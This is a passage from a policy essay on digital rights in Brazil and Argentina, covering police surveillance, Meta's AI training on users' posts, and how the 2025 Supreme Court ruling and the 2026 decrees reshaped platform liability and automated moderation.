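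Alimonti has also criticised Córtex, a surveillance platform run by Brazil's justice ministry. The Intercept Brasil reported in 2020 that Córtex connected government databases, including employment records with people's salaries, to thousands of roadside cameras that read number plates. Officers could follow a car across the country without a warrant.

The AI bill might do little to limit Córtex, which tracks people through their cars and so falls outside the limits on biometric identification. Simple plate matching may not meet the bill's definition of AI either, although searching the combined data for patterns could be high-risk. The LGPD doesn't fill this gap because it has an exception for public security. It calls for a separate statute, which Congress has not passed, although a commission of jurists delivered a draft in 2020. Deputies are now considering a bill that would reduce protection.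 It covers how platforms hand users' data to the police without prior judicial authorisation, and the Chamber fast-tracked it on 2 December 2026, as Grandi reported.

Argentina went further in 2024, and Alimonti criticised its new rules too. In May the security ministry issued a protocol for "cyberpatrolling", in which police monitor social networks and other open sources online. In July it created a unit for AI in security, whose tasks include patrolling social media, running facial recognition on live camera footage and using historical crime data to predict crimes.

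Both measures are ministerial resolutions, so they would fail the first question of the human rights test unless an existing statute authorised them. Police learn much more from software that collects someone's posts for years and links them to their face and friends than from reading a single post, which weakens the defence the ministry could offer that anyone may read a public post. People would also struggle to use their rights under the *José Alvear Restrepo* judgment if they didn't know that the police had a file on them.

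Brazil's bill would prohibit part of the Argentine programme. It would ban scoring a named person's likelihood of offending based on their personality or past behaviour. Mapping where burglaries are likely next week would probably still be legal. However, police who patrol poor districts more will record more crime there, and maps based on those records will lead them to keep patrolling the same districts.

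The Inter-American Commission's free expression rapporteur has also taken up surveillance, in a consultation and a report, but the rapporteur's recommendations don't bind governments.

### Users' posts as training data

Brazil's main dispute over training AI on personal data began in June 2024, when Meta changed its privacy policy to let it train generative AI on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Idec was among those who complained. On 2 July ANPD ordered Meta to stop or be fined R$50,000 a day. ANPD objected that Meta had given users too little information, made it hard to opt out and used children's data without proper safeguards. It also doubted Meta's legal basis, "legitimate interest", which lets a company process data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on people.

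Meta responded by suspending its generative AI tools in Brazil. On 30 August ANPD lifted the order after the company agreed to notify users, exclude the data of under-18s for the time being, and offer a simpler opt-out form that people without accounts could also use.

This was a limited win for users. Within two months, which is fast for a regulator, ANPD got better notices and some protection for children. But adults still had to object to keep their public posts from being used for training, and most people never fill in such forms.

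Neither Alimonti nor EFF seems to have said much about the case. The *José Alvear Restrepo* judgment concerned public bodies, so it does not directly apply to Meta, but by inference Alimonti would consider an opt-out a weak form of informational self-determination.

Congress is considering both privacy and copyright rules for training data. The Chamber's science and technology committee has approved PL 6706/25, which would amend Marco Civil so that data protection rules expressly cover data used by AI systems, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. PL 2338/2023 would make AI developers pay copyright holders, as Caldero noted. EFF may well side with developers on payment. It has argued in the United States that training on copyrighted works is generally fair use, and that new licensing duties would favour the largest companies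 because they can afford to pay. That argument concerns US copyright law and doesn't show what Alimonti thinks of the Brazilian clause.

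## Platform liability and automated moderation in Brazil

From 2014 to 2025, Brazilian law mostly left it to judges, rather than platforms, to decide whether a post someone had complained about was unlawful. Alimonti defended this arrangement. Since the Supreme Court ended most of it, Alimonti has argued for safeguards in the system that replaced it.

### The court-order rule

Under Article 19 of Marco Civil, a platform owed damages for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove the post. It could delete whatever its terms prohibited, but ignoring a complaint did not make it liable.

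Article 21 makes an exception for nude or sexual images published without consent. The platform becomes liable if it keeps the image up after the person shown sends a notice, a system known as notice and takedown. Copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material also fell outside the court-order rule.

Alimonti defended Article 19 on EFF's blog in December 2024, arguing that a company earns almost nothing from any single post but can lose a lot in a lawsuit, so it will delete too much if it risks liability. Legislators had already seen this happen with copyright complaints, and in 2014 they chose to let courts weigh the rights on each side. Alimonti accepted that platforms had since become far more powerful, but thought the rule still struck the right balance.

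The rule harmed people like the two women whose cases reached the Supreme Court (STF). The court's summary, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, describes both cases. One woman was a teacher who asked Google's old social network Orkut to delete a community that called her "ugly" and "unbearable". The other found a fake Facebook profile that used her name to insult people. Both companies left the material up until a judge intervened, and a fake profile can do a lot of harm in the weeks before a judge reviews the case.

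### How PL 2630 stalled

The Senate passed PL 2630, the "Fake News Bill", in 2020. Digital rights groups then helped remove a requirement that messaging apps make private messages traceable. After supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro stormed government buildings on 8 January 2023, and after a series of attacks in schools, President Lula's government proposed a tougher text with a duty of care that would require platforms to act diligently against a list of illegal practices.

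Alimonti's main intervention that year was a joint one. The international digital rights group Access Now prepared *Settled Human Rights Standards as Building Blocks for Platform Accountability and Regulation* with EFF, and the full version lists no author. Alimonti and Agneris Sampieri of Access Now signed the article presenting it, Access Now's *Brazil must hold digital platforms accountable using human rights standards*. The paper is therefore weaker evidence of Alimonti's own view than the 2024 post.

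The two organisations wanted Congress to regulate platforms. They supported risk assessments, transparency and appeals, and asked deputies to drop the duty of care. It referred to about 40 offences in six laws, and whoever drew up the list had been careless enough to include a hospital's failure to identify a newborn baby. They also objected to:

- a duty to report suspected threats to life to the authorities, which they feared could expose women looking for information about safe abortion;
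- an unnamed authority's power to suspend an entire app;
- six months' storage of extensive data about every removed post;
- legal immunity for what politicians post.

They asked for an independent regulator with civil society participation. They thought Anatel, whose users' committee Alimonti had once sat on, was a poor candidate.

The companies had more influence on the outcome. Agência Pública's *How Big Tech Killed Brazil's "Fake News Bill"* (2025) counted 203 logged visits to the Chamber by technology lobbyists between February and June. Meta gave evangelical deputies a document arguing that the bill could lead platforms to remove Bible verses, including one from Leviticus that prescribes death for sex between men. On 26 April 2023, a website run by the bill's opponents counted 236 deputies in favour and 193 against. Three days later, its count was 223 in favour and 228 against. The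 Chamber took the bill off its agenda on 2 May.

Part of this account comes from anonymous company staff and from the bill's rapporteur, who had reason to blame others. The website was not neutral either. But the visits are on record, and the lobbying was clearly intense. The bill's supporters lobbied too. Globo, Brazil's largest media group, backed the bill, which would have made platforms pay for news.

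The bill's failure was a setback for Alimonti. The bill covered only services with more than ten million monthly users in Brazil and used notice and takedown only during declared crises. Once it stalled, the Supreme Court's pending cases became the main way to change the rules. As EFF (2025) pointed out, those cases were about liability and monitoring, so the justices mostly sidelined risk assessments and other duties governing how platforms operate.

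### The June 2025 ruling

On 26 June 2025 the court held, by eight votes to three, that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional. It set new rules that apply until Congress legislates:

| Content or service | When the platform can be liable |
|---|---|
| Crimes and other unlawful acts in general; accounts reported as fake | If it fails to remove them after a notice, without any court order |
| Crimes against honour, such as defamation | Only if it disobeys a court order. Once a judge has found a post offensive, social networks must remove identical copies after a simple notice |
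| Paid advertisements, boosted posts and bot networks | Even without a notice, unless it proves that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time |
| Listed serious crimes: terrorism, attacks on democracy, incitement to suicide or self-harm, discrimination, crimes against women, sexual and other serious crimes against children, human trafficking | If it fails systemically to prevent or remove such content. A single post falls under the notice rule |
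| Email, closed video meetings and private messages | Only if it disobeys a court order |
| Online marketplaces | Under consumer law |

The fourth row covers the duty of care. A platform meets this duty by using the safest measures technically available for its type of service. The court did not define how much unlawful content amounts to a systemic failure. Massaro and Reis (2025) point out in *From Shield to Scrutiny* that one judge might find such a failure in ten posts while another might require hundreds.

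Under the ruling, the victim of the fake profile could now rely on a notice, but the teacher would still need a court order because her complaint was about her honour.

### A satirical post

Suppose a cartoonist posts a fake advertisement that shows a mayor selling umbrellas at bus stops she had promised to put roofs on, and the mayor's office reports it. Under the old rule, the platform could leave the cartoon up and wait for a judge to decide.

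If the mayor's lawyers call the cartoon defamation, they still need a court order. If they call it political violence against women, one of the listed crimes, the platform has to decide for itself whether to remove it. That claim is weak because the joke has nothing to do with the mayor's sex. But suppose the platform sees a 2% chance of losing a case that would cost it R$20,000. Keeping the cartoon then has an expected cost of R$400, while the cartoon earns the company a few centavos. If the platform deletes the cartoon as one of the listed crimes, it owes the cartoonist no compensation, even if a judge later orders it to restore the post.

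So a company that is 98% sure the cartoon is lawful still saves money by deleting it. Platforms have some reason to keep it, since people dislike services that delete their jokes, but very few users will leave over one cartoon.

### From over-removal to market power

Alimonti also argues that because large platforms receive too many posts for people to check, they will rely on AI, especially where the duty of care requires them to act before anyone complains. At that scale, even a fairly accurate filter makes many mistakes. Suppose users publish 10 million posts a day, of which 10,000 are unlawful. A filter that catches 95% of the unlawful posts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the lawful ones would delete 9,500 unlawful posts and nearly 50,000 lawful ones.

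Moderation errors also tend to affect posts of public importance. Alimonti cites platforms that restricted reports of police repression during protests in Chile, and Instagram's removal of images of the 2021 police killings in Jacarezinho, a poor neighbourhood of Rio de Janeiro. Automated filters can easily misclassify posts that document violence as posts that celebrate it.

These examples don't show that liability causes over-removal, because the Brazilian case happened while Article 19 was fully in force. But liability does give a company a reason to delete posts when it is less sure they are unlawful, even as AI improves. AI has improved greatly since 2023, when EFF and Access Now warned that language models worked less well outside English, but a better model only gives the company a better estimate of whether a post is unlawful. The company still decides how sure it has to be before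 it deletes the post.

Alimonti also argues that requiring every service to monitor what its users post would strengthen the large companies the rules were supposed to restrain. Meta and Google can afford filters, lawyers and round-the-clock moderators that a volunteer-run forum cannot. Some small services would close or never start, leaving the largest platforms with fewer rivals. Those platforms would also watch their users more closely and have more say over what people may publish.

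This last part is the least convincing. Data Privacy Brasil's *Beyond Digital Rights* argues that broad legal immunities for platforms have largely failed and that the digital economy has become more concentrated. If so, keeping Article 19 would not have protected small competitors by itself. The big companies also fought hard against stricter rules, which is odd if they stood to gain from them. Perhaps they disliked the cost more than they valued the advantage over smaller rivals. The worry about small services is much better founded, and Massaro and Reis share it.

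As alternatives, EFF proposed in June 2025 to regulate platforms' processes and business choices, end advertising based on surveillance of users' behaviour, and break the largest companies' hold on the market. The 2023 joint paper had also suggested interoperability, which would let people on different social networks communicate. In August 2026 Alimonti pointed to bill 4675/2025 on digital competition, which would allow Cade, Brazil's competition authority, to impose special obligations on the largest platforms. The bill was still before Congress, with no clear timetable.

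These measures would address the sources of platforms' power more directly than lawsuits over individual posts do, but they would do little for a woman who needs a fake profile taken down this week. The European Union's Digital Services Act, EFF's favourite example of process regulation, only partly supports EFF's position. It prohibits general monitoring obligations, as EFF wants, but a platform can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly. In that respect, the European law is closer to Brazil's new system than to Article 19.

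### The majority's reasons and the evidence so far

The majority held that Article 19 gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. According to Barata (2025), in *Brazil Supreme Court Ruling Redefines Framework for Platform Liability*, Justice Luiz Fux reasoned that the state must actively protect people's rights, including against private companies. He argued that platforms moderate content mainly to satisfy advertisers, so they won't deal properly with harmful posts unless the law requires it. He also argued that courts are too slow to prevent irreparable harm.

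The point about delay is strong, and Alimonti has no very good answer to it. The point about advertisers is true enough, but it also supports Alimonti's prediction, because a company that cares only about money will delete a lawful cartoon whenever that is cheaper than defending it.

Massaro and Reis, of the research centre InternetLab, take a middle position. They think Article 19 had become insufficient, but that notice and takedown encourages platforms to manage their legal risk instead of building fair procedures. The category of "unlawful acts" is so broad that it could cover arguments about drug policy or reproductive rights. They consider the exception for honour a major gain because powerful people often use defamation claims to harass journalists.

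Nobody appears to have measured over-removal in Brazil since the ruling, and Alimonti's best Brazilian evidence predates it. InternetLab found that appeals courts had refused more than 60% of requests to remove content in cases about free expression online. Abraji, the association of investigative journalists, found that judges had at some point granted about half of such requests. Many people evidently ask for removals they aren't entitled to. However, these were disputes people thought worth taking to court, and ordinary complaints to platforms may be more clear-cut.

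The court now requires platforms to publish annual transparency reports on the notices they receive. These reports will help, but a rise in removals could mean that platforms are removing more unlawful posts, as the court intended. To find out whether the deleted posts were unlawful, independent researchers would have to examine a random sample of them.

### The court's clarification and the decrees

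The court settled the appeals for clarification on 17 June 2026 and closed the case. *Proposta consolidada Ministro Dias Toffoli*, the rapporteur's consolidated text, records several changes. A platform can now avoid liability after a notice if it shows, following a careful review, that there was reasonable doubt about whether the post was unlawful. EFF had called for this a year earlier. The change helps the cartoonist, although a careful review still costs the platform more than it earns from the cartoon.

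The justices also extended the court-order rule to civil claims about honour and to services that don't interfere in the flow of information. This should protect some small, simple services, depending on how judges define interference. But platforms are now jointly liable with the user who posted the content. A claimant can therefore demand the full amount from the company, which is usually easier to find and has more money.

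The court gave platforms 60 days to put the duty of care into practice, according to Agência Brasil's *Supreme Court confirms online platforms can be held liable for user-generated content* (2026).

The government had already issued two decrees in May. Diário Oficial da União's *Decreto nº 12.975* (2026) contains the general rules, and Decree 12.976 covers online violence against women. Alimonti assessed both in August as sole author of EFF's *Intermediary Liability in Brazil* (2026). The post also calls the first decree 12.795, but the correct number, published in the official gazette, is 12.975.

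Alimonti praised the rules on notice and appeals. A platform that removes a post must tell both the author and the person who complained, give specific reasons and explain how to appeal. It must also take steps against abusive complaints. When assessing a complaint, it must consider context, religious freedom and whether the post is informative, critical or satirical. The court had left most of these procedures to the companies.

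The protection for satire, however, belongs to an article on removing criminal content, while the court's ruling also makes platforms liable for unlawful acts that aren't crimes. If the mayor made a purely civil claim unrelated to her honour, the platform would have to rely on the court's more general exception for reasonable doubt.

Alimonti's strongest objection is to Article 16-H. When a platform identifies content related to crimes, it must send the authorities the post and the information needed to identify who is responsible. Alimonti called this "a disastrous step beyond" preventing the spread of unlawful posts, because platforms would apparently hand over users' identities without a court order. The wording supports that reading, because another article in the decree, on technical connection data, expressly refers to the parts of Marco Civil that require court orders, and Article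 16-H does not. The duty in Article 16-H is also much broader than the one in PL 2630 that EFF and Access Now opposed, which covered only threats to life. The justice ministry still has to set the details and could add safeguards.

Alimonti thinks the decree on violence against women defines such violence so broadly that platforms could remove legitimate criticism. The definition includes acts that cause "psychological, political, or economic suffering". Most effective criticism of a politician causes some political suffering, so politicians could cite this wording to get criticism removed.

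Alimonti also worried about private messages. The decree exempts messaging apps from the new duties but not "open groups", which it does not define. The court stated in June that judges can order messaging and email services to remove content from private communications, which could create pressure to weaken end-to-end encryption.

### ANPD as platform regulator

The decrees put ANPD in charge of supervising platforms' new duties. Alimonti welcomed the agency's openness to civil society but argued that it cannot punish breaches of content rules, because only a statute can give it that power. Marco Civil provides penalties for violations of its privacy provisions, and ANPD's other powers come from the LGPD and a 2025 law on protecting children online. The human rights test for government AI also starts by requiring a basis in law.

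CGI.br, on which Alimonti once held a seat, disagrees about the decrees. In its *Nota Pública sobre os Decretos nos. 12.975/2026 e 12.976/2026* (2026), it said ANPD's role was consistent with its powers under the children's law and denied that the removal rules endangered free expression. Rená (2026), in *O Tecnobrega da regulação de plataformas*, offered a more pragmatic defence, arguing that ANPD is the best arbiter available while Congress refuses to act.

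Alimonti has the better argument on penalties. A power to protect children doesn't obviously include a power to fine a platform over what adults post to each other. The court's June text recognises that the government may organise the regulation, supervision and investigation of platforms' duties, but it doesn't mention penalties. ANPD could therefore end up able to investigate a platform but not fine it.

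The decree limits the risk of censorship by barring ANPD from penalising a platform solely for keeping or removing an isolated post, and from sending platforms notices about individual posts. Alimonti would also like the decree to make the government more open about its own requests. Since 2016, federal bodies have had to publish annual figures on how often they ask providers for subscriber data, but Alimonti says they generally don't.

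Both decrees took effect in July 2026 and already face a legal challenge. A group called ABLE has asked for their suspension, arguing that the government did not study their impact and that the decrees could drive out small platforms (Machado da Costa, 2026, *Governo regulou big techs no escuro, diz ação*). By September, technology companies also feared that a justice ministry initiative would lead parts of the government to compete to write the rules (Machado da Costa, 2026, *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs*).

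ANPD opened a channel in October for complaints about platforms that break the decrees. Macia (2026) reported in *ANPD abre canal para denúncias contra redes sociais por descumprimento de decretos* that the agency will normally deal with them collectively. The agency may also set lighter duties for small providers. It consulted the public on the new rules until 17 August, and its *Agenda Regulatória 2027-2028* lists Marco Civil first, so small services will probably wait until at least 2027 to learn what relief they will get.
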